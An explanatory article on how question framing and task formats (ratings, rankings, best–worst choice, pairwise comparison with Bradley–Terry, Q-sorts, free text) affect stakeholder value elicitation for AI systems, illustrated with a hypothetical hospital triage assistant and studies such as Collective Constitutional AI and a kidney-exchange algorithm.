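# Framing effects in eliciting stakeholder values for specifying AI behaviour

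## What it means to ask people for an AI system's values

Value elicitation means asking people questions, or setting them tasks, to learn what they consider important. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use it when technical knowledge does not settle how a system should behave, for example how readily a chatbot should refuse a request, or which of two patients an algorithm should put first. They ask stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, operates or oversees the system and anyone whose life it affects. Value specification is the next step, when developers turn the answers into something that determines the system's behaviour, such as numerical weights, training data or written rules. Psychologists have known for decades that people's answers can change with how a question is put. They call this a framing effect, and it raises doubt about how far developers can rely on the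 answers.

### From an answer to a behaviour

In a hypothetical case, a hospital plans an AI assistant for its emergency department. The assistant will read what arriving patients type about their symptoms and suggest to the triage nurse how soon each patient needs a doctor. Letting it read records from a patient's other clinics will make it more accurate, but the patient will lose some privacy. It will also catch more emergencies if patients cannot decline it, though this takes away some of their autonomy. The hospital decides to ask patients, nurses and managers how the assistant should weigh privacy, accuracy and patient autonomy.

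Somebody has to choose whom to ask. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) treats this as a problem for social choice theory, the study of how groups reach collective decisions. Projects have made the choice in very different ways. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults to represent the United States by age, gender, income and geography, and asked them for rules to govern a chatbot. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data. The hospital could likewise exclude patients who have never heard of triage software, which would make its data cleaner but give some of the people the assistant will sort no say.

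The hospital then has to pose the question, and respondents usually need help understanding what kind of answer it is looking for. Huang and colleagues gave their participants 21 example statements to start from, because people in pilots without examples were often confused. They thought the examples were unlikely to have had much influence on the final result, since 275 statements remained after moderation, but they did not measure that influence.

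Recording people's answers loses some of what they meant. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which people compared two replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The researchers then reduced each judgement to a choice of A or B before training on it, so a slight preference counted the same as a strong one.

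*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) calls aggregation, the combining of many answers into one result, "another value-laden process", because different methods may favour different stakeholders. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by estimating the probability that a member of each cluster of like-minded participants would agree with it, then multiplying those probabilities. If 90% of one cluster and 40% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.36. A statement that 65% of each cluster supports scores 0.42 and wins, although a simple average would tie them if the clusters were equal in size. The hospital would face a similar choice of method if it had heard from 600 patients and 20 managers.

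The last step turns the result into behaviour. Huang and colleagues produced written rules. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's list of principles, then merged near-duplicates by hand and trained a model on the outcome. Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, produced numerical weights for a kidney exchange, which matches patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them to other such pairs. They asked people which patient characteristics could fairly count (most rejected race), had them choose between patient profiles that differed only on acceptable characteristics, and estimated a weight for each profile. The algorithm used the weights only to break ties between solutions that achieved the maximum number of transplants, but the weights still considerably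 changed the chances of patients with hard-to-match blood types.

The order of the profiles mattered in that system, but the exact weights made little difference. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up, points out that, as a result, an algorithm built this way will always choose the higher-scoring patient over the lower-scoring one. A modest majority among survey respondents becomes a rule without exceptions, so any feature of the survey that changes which profile the majority prefers also changes the rule.

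### How annotators' choices shape a language model

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator, whose job is to judge such outputs, prefers the second reply. A separate model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give preferred replies higher scores. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they began with.

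The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If s_A and s_B are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

If choices split evenly, the scores are equal, and if they split three to one in favour of A, A scores about 1.1 points higher. Only the gap between scores matters, because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The scores also don't show why people chose as they did. The annotator in the South African example may have wanted the right name, liked the caution, or preferred a longer reply.

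Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made the method well known with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine replies at a time; ranking nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that they had captured the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values.

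Developers now combine RLHF with several other training methods and use AI-generated judgements as well as human ones. As Lambert notes, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between the two in the latest models. When developers use human judgements, the standard method assumes that each person has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that pooling the judgements recovers the truth when people disagree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have worked hard on pooling but have seldom checked the other two assumptions. Framing effects are relevant to both of these neglected assumptions.

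### Frames and framing effects

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, established the term "frame" in decision research. They used it to mean a person's own conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. A questionnaire's designer controls only the wording, so a narrower definition is more useful for elicitation. Under this definition, a frame is a feature of a question's presentation that does not change the options or their consequences. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change of frame.

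In their best-known experiment, they asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A, the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. They chose between Program C, under which 400 people would die, and Program D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although its outcome is the same as A's.

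If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Bradley–Terry scores from the first group's choices would put the certain programme about 0.9 points ahead of the gamble, while scores from the second group's choices would put it about 1.3 points behind. Systems trained on the two sets of answers would therefore favour opposite programmes.

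Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians and university faculty, so expertise did not prevent it. Later studies have mostly found a smaller but reliable effect. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% of choices went to the certain option when outcomes were described as gains and 41% when they were described as losses. That is a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries also found the effect. Kühberger thinks the effect points to ways of judging that usually serve people well, and he does not conclude that people are irrational.

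The disease problem is a case of equivalency framing, in which two descriptions report the same facts. The hospital would be doing this if it told some nurses that the assistant catches 95 of every 100 emergencies and others that it misses 5. Much of what people call framing is instead emphasis framing, in which each description highlights a different consideration. In an example Kühberger takes from the political scientist James Druckman, a speaker can present government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. The hospital could likewise introduce the sharing of records as a way to avoid missing a stroke, or as a stranger's access to a patient's psychiatric history. Both descriptions may be true, and a patient who answers them differently may be responding to a real reason each time. Giving different answers to "catches 95" and "misses 5" is much harder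 to defend.

### What can change between two versions of a question

Wording is only one of the things that can differ when two teams set out to ask about the same value.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The assistant catches 95 of 100 emergencies | The assistant misses 5 of 100 emergencies |
| Response format | Rate the importance of privacy from 0 to 100 | Choose between an assistant that reads outside records and one that does not |
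| Options offered | Read all outside records, or none | Read all, read none, or ask the patient each time |
| Stated role or purpose | Answer as a patient, for a research study | Answer as the person in charge of the waiting room, to set the assistant's rules |

The response format, meaning the kind of answer a task allows, can affect the preferences people express. Grüne-Yanoff's *Framing* (2016) describes experiments in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic elicited preferences over the same prospects by different procedures and got inconsistent results. Because of such findings, some theorists count the procedure itself as a kind of frame.

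Changes to the options need more care. A patient who would have chosen "read none" but picks "ask me each time" once it is available has not contradicted herself, because the new version lets her express a preference that the old one did not. The hospital should worry if the extra option reverses the order in which people rank the other two. Changing the respondent's role or the stated purpose can also change the question. A nurse who answers for the whole waiting room has other people's interests to consider, and if the hospital really will build its rules from the answers, people may want to know that. Huang and colleagues told their participants that their answers would be used in this way. Such changes are frames in the strict sense only when the options and consequences stay the same, and in practice it is often unclear whether they have.

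People's answers also change when the question stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In the exchange, a user typed "Hello" and a chatbot replied with a friendly greeting. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that laypeople's choices about hypothetical kidney allocations shifted within days. Such inconsistency can be mistaken for a framing effect. If a nurse rates privacy at 60 on Monday and at 80 on Thursday under a new wording, the hospital cannot tell whether the wording changed her answer without knowing how much nurses' ratings vary when they see the Monday wording twice.

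The disease problem does not have this weakness, because random changes of mind would pull both groups towards an even split and could not put large majorities of the two groups on opposite sides.

Suppose the hospital has done this properly and finds that most respondents let the assistant read outside records under one wording, most refuse under an equivalent wording, and chance does not explain the difference. The hospital must still choose a single setting for the software. Researchers disagree about what it can learn from an answer that a different frame would have changed. Some would look for a stable value behind both answers and try to measure it better. Others think that people formed each answer as they gave it, from whatever the question brought to mind. Some would ask whether the people affected had taken part on fair terms, and others would treat the answers as evidence for a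 decision that somebody else must make and defend.

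## Ranking, sorting and comparison tasks

The hospital could ask its question about privacy, accuracy and patient autonomy in at least seven ways. Suppose one of its nurses cares most about privacy, almost as much about accuracy, and much less about whether patients can decline the assistant. The task the hospital gives her affects what it learns about these priorities.

| Task | What the nurse does | What the hospital records |
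|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives privacy 90 out of 100, accuracy 85 and autonomy 40 | Three separate numbers |
| Full ranking | Puts privacy first, accuracy second and autonomy third | An order without distances |
| Best–worst choice | Picks the most and least important of five items, then does the same for other sets | How often she put each item at the top or bottom |
| Point allocation | Divides 100 points as 45, 40 and 15 | Shares of a fixed total |
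| Pairwise comparison | Chooses privacy over accuracy, then accuracy over autonomy | One winner per pair |
| Q-sort | Places several dozen statements on a fixed grid | A column number for every statement |
| Free text | Writes "Keep records private unless someone could die" | The codes a researcher gives her sentence |

### Ratings and rankings

In a rating task, people judge items one at a time on a scale, so they can give two values the same number or rate everything high or low. But people use scales differently. If one person rates three values 60, 55 and 10, and another rates each of them 30 points higher, the gaps between the values are the same. The first person may care less about all three, or she may just avoid high numbers. Analysts can remove this difference by subtracting each person's average from her ratings, but they then also lose any real difference in how much people care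 overall.

In a ranking task, people put the whole list in order. The hospital learns that the nurse places privacy ahead of accuracy, but not that she considers them almost equally important. It also can't distinguish her from someone who gives the same order but cares little about any of the three.

Researchers who study personal values have argued for decades over whether to use ranking or rating. Most early work used ranking. In the psychologist Milton Rokeach's 1973 Value Survey, people ordered two lists, one of life goals and one of ways of behaving. Supporters of ranking reason that values matter most when they compete, so the task should make people choose. People who rate values can call all of them very important. Critics answer that ranking a long list is slow, difficult and nearly impossible by telephone. Ranking also builds a negative correlation into the data, because one value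 can rise only if another falls. If respondents ordered the hospital's three values at random, the ranks of any two would correlate at −0.5, and an analyst might mistake this for a real conflict between them.

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist whose theory of basic values several AI researchers have borrowed, asked people to rate values rather than rank them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* describes four of his questionnaires, including the Human Values Scale of the European Social Survey. According to GESIS, a German social science institute, this scale offers six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and the score for each of ten values is the mean of the answers to its items. People find rating easier than ranking, it works with longer lists, and a rating scale can include an answer for values they reject.

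Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that ranking and rating tasks put a sample's values in a similar overall order but implied different underlying dimensions. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argued that ratings were the more valid measure. Which task a designer should use depends largely on the decision to be made. The hospital must know which value to prioritise when the assistant cannot serve both, and a ranking addresses that directly. To learn whether patients care enough about privacy to stay away, it would also need to know how strongly they care, which a ranking doesn't show.

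Ratings also depend on which quality people are asked to rate. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people in the United States to propose what organisations should do about the harms of generative AI in the news. Another 86 people then rated the proposals by agreement, on a seven-point scale, and by priority, as low, medium or high. Two thirds of the agreement ratings were a 6 or a 7, so agreement alone did little to separate the proposals.

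Priority and agreement ratings did not always match. "News publishers should limit the use of AI in journalism" averaged 2.62 out of 3 for priority, but raters were divided on whether they agreed with it. The standard deviation of their agreement ratings was 2.22 points, compared with an average of 1.5 across all proposals. Raters mostly accepted proposals for local communities to act but gave them low priority. A single question about importance would not have distinguished these cases. The averages for individual proposals are rough because some rest on only a handful of ratings per scenario. It is also unclear how someone who opposes a proposal should rate its priority.

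The scale's labels, the number of points on it, the preceding items and the introduction can all frame a rating task. Barnett and colleagues' raters first read a story, written by the language model GPT-4, in which the harm had already happened, and then judged each proposal as a way to prevent it. A story about a newsroom that had used AI well might have drawn different ratings. In a ranking task, the designer also chooses the starting order of the list and whether to allow ties. If a hospital forbids ties, a nurse who values privacy and accuracy equally must still rank one above the other, and may keep the order in which they were listed.

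### Best–worst choice and point allocation

Best–worst choice breaks a long ranking into smaller questions. People see a few items, pick the most and least important, and repeat this with other sets. With five items, the two picks give the order of seven of the ten pairs, because the most important item ranks above the other four and the three middle items rank above the least important.

Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues used this task in Germany for *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems* (2024). They drew eleven statements from ethics guidelines and academic work, and arranged them in eleven sets of five so that each statement appeared five times in total and twice with each other statement. They randomised the order of the statements and the sets. Each participant first read about one of four applications (recruitment, predictive policing,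 self-driving vehicles or hospital delivery robots). Of the 457 people who started, 225 finished, and more than half of those were students.

The researchers scored each statement by subtracting the number of times people chose it as least important from the number of times they chose it as most important, then dividing by the number of times it appeared. The statement that AI should not harm people scored highest, at 0.28. It appeared 1,125 times, and people chose it as most important 373 times and least important 56 times. The statement that users should know when a system uses AI ranked last for every application and scored −0.52 overall.

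Subtracting "least" choices from "most" choices can give a statement a middling score either because people are indifferent to it or because they disagree about it, and a designer would want to know which. Privacy ranked seventh with a score of about −0.01, from 134 "most" and 143 "least" choices. The statement that training data should be correct and complete had almost the same score, but from 201 "most" and 209 "least" choices. People passed over privacy about three quarters of the time, and they picked the training-data statement about 50% more often than privacy.

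Some ranks changed considerably between applications. Privacy came fourth for recruitment but eighth for policing and for vehicles, and human control over the system's decisions came fourth for policing but tenth for vehicles. These are not strictly framing effects, because the consequences differ between applications. A person can review a police prediction before acting on it but can hardly approve each steering adjustment a vehicle makes. Only 46 to 69 people answered for each application, so shifts of one or two places may be due to chance, but the larger shifts are a reason not to apply one system's ranking to another.

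The choice of statements also had a large influence on the results. Four of the eleven statements were about transparency, and they ranked fifth, sixth, ninth and eleventh. If the survey had included only one of them, transparency could have looked moderately important or not important at all, depending on which one. The single privacy statement combined control over personal data with protection from misuse, so respondents could not favour one without the other.

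In point allocation, people divide a fixed number of points, often 100, among the items. If a nurse gives 45 points to privacy, 40 to accuracy and 15 to a third value, her answer shows that privacy is only just ahead of accuracy, which a ranking would not show. The task also makes her trade the values off against each other, which a rating task would not. It still does not show how much she cares about the values overall, because someone who cares about none of them also has 100 points to divide.

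The designer influences answers here mainly through the item list, since every new item draws on the same budget. If the hospital splits privacy into "who can read my records" and "how long the hospital keeps them", a nurse who likes to give every item something may give privacy more in total. An example in the instructions, or sliders that start from an equal split, may also draw people towards particular numbers.

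### Pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Pairwise comparison, the usual task for RLHF annotators, is quick but doesn't record how strong a preference is or the reason for it. Without a "no preference" button, people who cannot decide must still choose. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 3 for three values to 55 for eleven. Researchers can ask about a subset of the pairs and use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the rest.

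The model gives each option *i* a positive strength *p_i* and sets the probability that a person chooses *i* over *j* at

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Reward models use the same formula written with exponents, so a score *s* in a reward model corresponds to a strength of e^s here. The ratio p_i / p_j gives the odds that a person chooses *i* over *j*.

Suppose 70% of the hospital's respondents choose privacy over accuracy. The odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. Suppose also that 60% choose accuracy over autonomy, at odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. When the hospital multiplies the two ratios, the strength of accuracy cancels out:

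(p_privacy / p_accuracy) × (p_accuracy / p_autonomy) = p_privacy / p_autonomy = 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5.

The model therefore predicts that about 78% of respondents (3.5 / 4.5) would choose privacy over autonomy, although the hospital has never asked them to compare the two.

The prediction holds only if each option has the same strength in every comparison, but people may not choose that way. A patient might think about medical danger when comparing privacy with accuracy, and about who is in charge when comparing privacy with autonomy. Suppose the hospital does ask the third question and only 55% choose privacy. No set of strengths can produce 70%, 60% and 55% together. If each pair has the same number of answers, the best fit is about 62%, 52% and 63%. Every figure is about eight points off, and accuracy's lead over autonomy almost disappears. The hospital couldn't tell this from the scores alone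 and would have to compare the model's predictions with the raw percentages.

Pooling can cause the same problem even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose a third of respondents rank privacy first, then accuracy, then autonomy; another third rank accuracy, autonomy, privacy; and the rest rank autonomy, privacy, accuracy. Privacy then beats accuracy by two to one, accuracy beats autonomy by two to one, and autonomy beats privacy by two to one. The model gives all three values equal scores, as it would if everyone had chosen at random.

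### From choices to a rule in kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues' *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* is an early example of a project that went all the way from survey answers to a working rule. The researchers ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They began by having a hundred people each name, in free text, four patient characteristics that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to.

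Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. Age had 80 mentions as something the policy should consider, health behaviour such as drinking had 53, and general health had 44. Having dependents had only 18, so the team kept the top three. The instructions had given age as an example, which the researchers acknowledged had probably raised its count. They also suspected that more people would have supported considering a criminal record if asked directly, since only nine had suggested it.

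The team then reduced each characteristic to two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people imagined that they had one kidney to give and chose between the patients in every pair. Half saw the two profiles in each pair in swapped positions, so that a habit of picking the upper one would cancel out.

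From the resulting 8,092 choices, the researchers estimated a Bradley–Terry strength for each profile, setting the young, healthy, light drinker at 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with skin cancer scored 0.003. The researchers warned against concluding that the first patient's life matters four times as much as the second's. The gap reflects how rarely people chose anyone over the top profile, and nearly everyone can share a preference without holding it strongly.

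Because the survey had not asked anyone to weigh different numbers of people, the researchers used the strengths only as weights for breaking ties. Among the solutions with the most transplants, the algorithm chose the one with the highest total strength. In simulations covering five years, it matched about 62% of patient–donor pairs with or without the weights. With the weights, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. To check that the order mattered more than the exact weights, the researchers reran the simulations with almost equal weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and got nearly the same matches.

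The team offered this as a proof of concept and did not recommend using the weights in a real exchange. Many of the team's design choices could have changed the result. If the ages had been 45 and 55, or the cancer still active, people might have ordered the profiles differently. The instruction to imagine allocating a kidney also put respondents in the position of an official rather than a patient who might need one.

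### Q-sorts

The psychologist William Stephenson developed the Q-sort to study a person's whole point of view. The researcher first collects the range of statements people make about an issue and chooses a representative set. Each participant then places every statement on a grid running from least to most agreed with, or least to most important. The grid fixes how many statements go in each column, with more in the middle than at the ends, so adding a statement to a full top column means moving another down.

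The analysis groups people. Ordinary factor analysis looks for questions that tend to get similar answers across many respondents. In Q methodology, the researcher looks for respondents who arranged the statements in similar ways. The first step is to correlate each person's sort with everyone else's. If the columns run symmetrically around zero, the correlation between two people is

r = 1 − Σd² / (2Σs²),

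where *d* is the difference between the columns in which they put a statement and *s* is the column number. Take a small grid for nine statements, with one place at +2, two at +1, three at 0, two at −1 and one at −2. Here Σs² is 12. Two nurses who agree on everything except which of two statements belongs at +2 and which at +1 have a correlation of 0.92. If they instead swap the statements at +2 and −2, it falls to −0.33. Factor analysis then finds a few typical sorts that account for most of these correlations, and the researcher reads the statements at the ends of each one to work out what viewpoint it expresses.

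Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, wrote 140 moral statements and gave them to both people and language models. They used Schwartz's theory to check that the statements missed no area of values. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements into nine columns, with 8 places in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Three viewpoints emerged, which the researchers named Empathic Protection (defined by 22 people's sorts), Civic Decency (eight) and Liberty & Accountability (five). Leaving out any one person barely changed the viewpoints. A sample this small can show that a viewpoint exists but not how common it is in a population.

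Twelve language models ranked the 140 statements, and the researchers cut each ranking into columns of the same sizes. They repeated this ten times at each of two randomness settings. The models' average orderings resembled the human viewpoints only weakly. The median correlation between a model and its closest viewpoint was 0.14, and the highest was 0.33. Two of the models gave an identical sort every time, but this consistency did not make them resemble the human viewpoints closely. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average orderings correlated at only 0.10 and 0.30 with the originals, though they ran each wording just three times. On this evidence, a developer who used a model in place of human respondents would get different priorities.

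A frame can enter a Q-sort through the choice of statements, the shape of the grid, the labels at its ends and the instruction. The forced grid needs the most careful interpretation, because someone who agrees with all 140 statements must still put 56 of them below the middle column. A negative score therefore does not necessarily mean she rejects the statement. Zheng and colleagues asked all participants to explain in a sentence or two the 16 statements they had placed at the extremes, which helps distinguish rejection from placement forced by the grid.

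### Free text and codebooks

With free text, respondents name the values themselves. A researcher then turns their sentences into data, usually with a codebook (a list of categories with rules for applying them). The person who reads the answers therefore makes many of the decisions that a survey designer would otherwise make before sending out the questions.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants had written two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. One researcher read every answer and tried out her own labels on 400 of them. The pair then adopted a codebook based on Schwartz's values, adding categories such as human likeness and narrowing "social order" to mean the safety limits on a chatbot. For each value an answer mentioned, the researcher recorded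 whether the writer wanted it, opposed it or had mixed views.

Truthfulness came first, with 49% of people asking for it, and no other value exceeded 23%. Only 2% asked for privacy, but the other 98% may still care about it, because the answers averaged 40 words and people wrote whatever came to mind first. Barnett and colleagues' study also shows that counting mentions can be misleading. Only one person in their brainstorming survey proposed that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms, but the people who later rated the idea gave it an average of 6.24 out of 7 for agreement.

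The counts also depend on who does the coding. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two researchers' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly over what belonged under codes such as helpfulness and customisation. The question also influenced the answers. It invited people to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, with professional assistance and storytelling as examples, and many of those who asked for adaptation drew that same distinction.

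Free text can preserve meanings and conditions that the other tasks remove. Among the people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted cited sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and some wanted facts that others would find offensive. In a rating task, all of them might have given truthfulness the top score. Others attached conditions, including one who wrote that the AI should "never sound human, unless otherwise asked". If that person had been asked to choose between a warm reply and a plain one, the data would have shown the choice but not the condition.

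## The view that stable values exist and can be measured

A nurse's rating, ranking and written answer can differ even though her priorities have not changed. Survey researchers and psychometricians (who measure traits that can't be observed directly, such as attitudes) have often assumed that answers like these reflect stable values. If they are right, a framing effect means that the question needs improving, and a hospital that measures carefully can still find out what its nurses and patients value.

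### A value, a frame and an error

On this view, every answer has three parts:

answer = the person's value + the effect of the frame + random error.

Suppose a nurse's concern for privacy is 70 on a 100-point scale. A wording that mentions strangers reading records adds 8 points and distraction subtracts 5, so she answers 73. Her hospital cannot recover the three parts from that one number, but it can design a survey that separates them. If it asks people the same question twice in quick succession, their values and the frame stay the same, so differences between the two answers come from error. If it randomly assigns people to one of two wordings, any gap between the group averages that is too large to be chance comes from the frame.

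Random assignment shows only the difference in ratings between the two wordings. If the first wording raises ratings by 8 points and the second has no effect, the results look the same as if people's values were 4 points higher, the first wording raised ratings by 4 and the second lowered them by 4. The hospital would know that the wording matters, but not which version measures people's values more accurately.

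Political scientists have argued about this model since 1964, when Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions often correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. He concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, chosen almost at random by people with no real opinion. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead blamed vague questions and response categories, and estimated that the error they caused accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe Achen and others as holding that people have "true attitudes" that are overwhelmingly stable, even though their survey answers fluctuate a great deal.

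Weak correlations are less damaging to this position than they look. If values stay the same between interviews and errors are independent, the correlation between two answers equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from values. At a correlation of 0.4, the other 60% is error. Averaging several questions about the same value helps, because independent errors partly cancel. If single answers correlate at *r*, averages of *k* equally good questions correlate at

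kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When *r* is 0.4, averages of five questions correlate at 0.77 and averages of ten at 0.87. A long questionnaire could therefore measure a value well even if each question alone measured it poorly.

Real changes of opinion would also weaken the correlation, and Zaller and Feldman point out that two interviews cannot distinguish them from random fluctuation. A third interview can help separate the two. If opinions drift steadily and people report them perfectly, a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring interviews falls to 0.16 between the first and the third. If opinions never change and all the inconsistency is error, it stays at 0.4. But it also stays at 0.4 if 40% of people have fixed opinions and the other 60% toss a coin each time. Achen's explanation and Converse's can therefore fit the same correlations, and *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, written more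 than half a century after Converse, still describes a debate between them.

Some apparent framing effects may also occur because the question teaches people something. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion*, mention the argument that many priming effects, in which an earlier cue changes a later answer, are actually effects of information. If a patient learns from the question that outside records include psychiatric notes, and then refuses to share them, the patient may have applied the same value to a new fact.

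RLHF already relies on a version of the measurement model. Liu and colleagues describe its purpose as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy human comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random error but has no separate term for the frame, so instructions to annotators that favour cautious replies raise the scores of those replies.

### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose 60% of the hospital's respondents prefer option X and 40% prefer option Y, and each person independently has a 15% chance of picking the wrong one. Those who prefer X and answer correctly make up 51% of all respondents, and those who prefer Y but pick X by mistake make up another 6%. X therefore gets 57% of the answers, which is a smaller majority but still a majority. X would keep its majority at any error rate below 50%, provided the rate was the same for both groups.

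The hospital could also correct the figure. If it asked everyone twice, about a quarter would change their answer (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5%), and it could calculate the 15% error rate from that. The true share is then (0.57 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15), or 60%.

Now suppose nobody makes random errors, but the wording moves a fifth of X's supporters to Y. Only 48% now answer X, so X loses its majority. Asking again with the same wording would not expose the problem, because each person would give the same answer as before. A larger sample makes the problem worse. The hospital has about a 30% chance of seeing a majority for X by luck with 100 respondents, but almost no chance with 10,000. It would then report the wrong winner with great confidence.

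Random errors can distort results in a similar way if one side makes more of them. If 60% of people support X, but X's supporters err 30% of the time and Y's supporters 5%, only 44% answer X. This is a practical worry for AI developers because Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators also tended to rate harmful prompts more leniently.

### How economists treat frames

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices, so they need a way to handle choices that depend on the frame. In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write each choice problem as a pair made up of a set of options, *A*, and a frame, *f*. The frame is observable information, such as the order of names on a ballot, that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. They describe a person's behaviour as a rule that gives her choice for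 each pair.

Recording the frame prevents some mistaken conclusions. In one of their examples, a person takes the first acceptable item on a list. If the hospital shuffled its list of options without recording the order, it would see her choose each acceptable option at some point. It might conclude that she was indifferent between them, even if she liked one far more than the others.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for what a planner may conclude from choices that change with framing. Roughly, option *x* counts as better than option *y* for a person if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame. Where her choices conflict, they advise the planner to accept the ambiguity. Suppose a nurse switches between "read all records" and "ask the patient each time" as the wording changes, but never picks "read none" when either of the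 others is available. The hospital can rule out "read none" on her behalf, but her choices don't settle which of the other two it should pick.

They also suggest that a planner can tell frames from real features of an option by imagining making the choice for the person. A red car is still red if somebody else picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The timing of the choice and the way the alternatives are presented belong to the act of choosing. By this test, how long the hospital keeps outside records is part of the option, and whether the question is worded as "catches 95" or "misses 5" is part of the frame.

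Some cases remain hard, such as a patient who refuses to share her records when she is well but agrees when she seeks care for chest pain. She may think more clearly at home, or she may appreciate the danger only when she is in it. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of conflict between choices made at different times and conclude that the choices alone cannot settle it. An analyst may exclude choices made when a frame confused or manipulated the person, but has to justify doing so.

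### What 70% and 40% can tell the hospital

Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs each person's choices under several frames, but a survey usually shows each person only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what a planner can learn from such a survey. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns respondents to two wordings, and 70% choose privacy under the first but 40% under the second.

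If the first wording can only push people towards privacy, anyone who chooses it under the second wording would also have chosen it under the first, so 40% of people choose privacy under both. By the same reasoning, the 30% who reject it under the first wording would also reject it under the second. The remaining 30% choose privacy only under the first wording. The hospital has learned the size of each group without asking anyone twice, although it cannot identify every member. Of the 70% who choose consistently, 57% choose privacy.

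Goldin and Reck need four assumptions to infer preferences from these choices. The frame must not change what people prefer. The frame a person sees must be unrelated to how they would choose, which random assignment ensures. People who would choose the same option under both frames must prefer that option. And the frame must move everyone it affects in the same direction.

The last assumption could easily fail. A wording that stresses missed strokes might lead most patients to share their records but make a suspicious few refuse because they feel the hospital is trying to persuade them. The table shows three populations that would all produce the hospital's 70% and 40%.

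| Would choose privacy | Nobody goes against the frame | 10% go against it | 30% go against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under both wordings | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Under neither | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Only under the first | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Only under the second | 0% | 10% | 30% |

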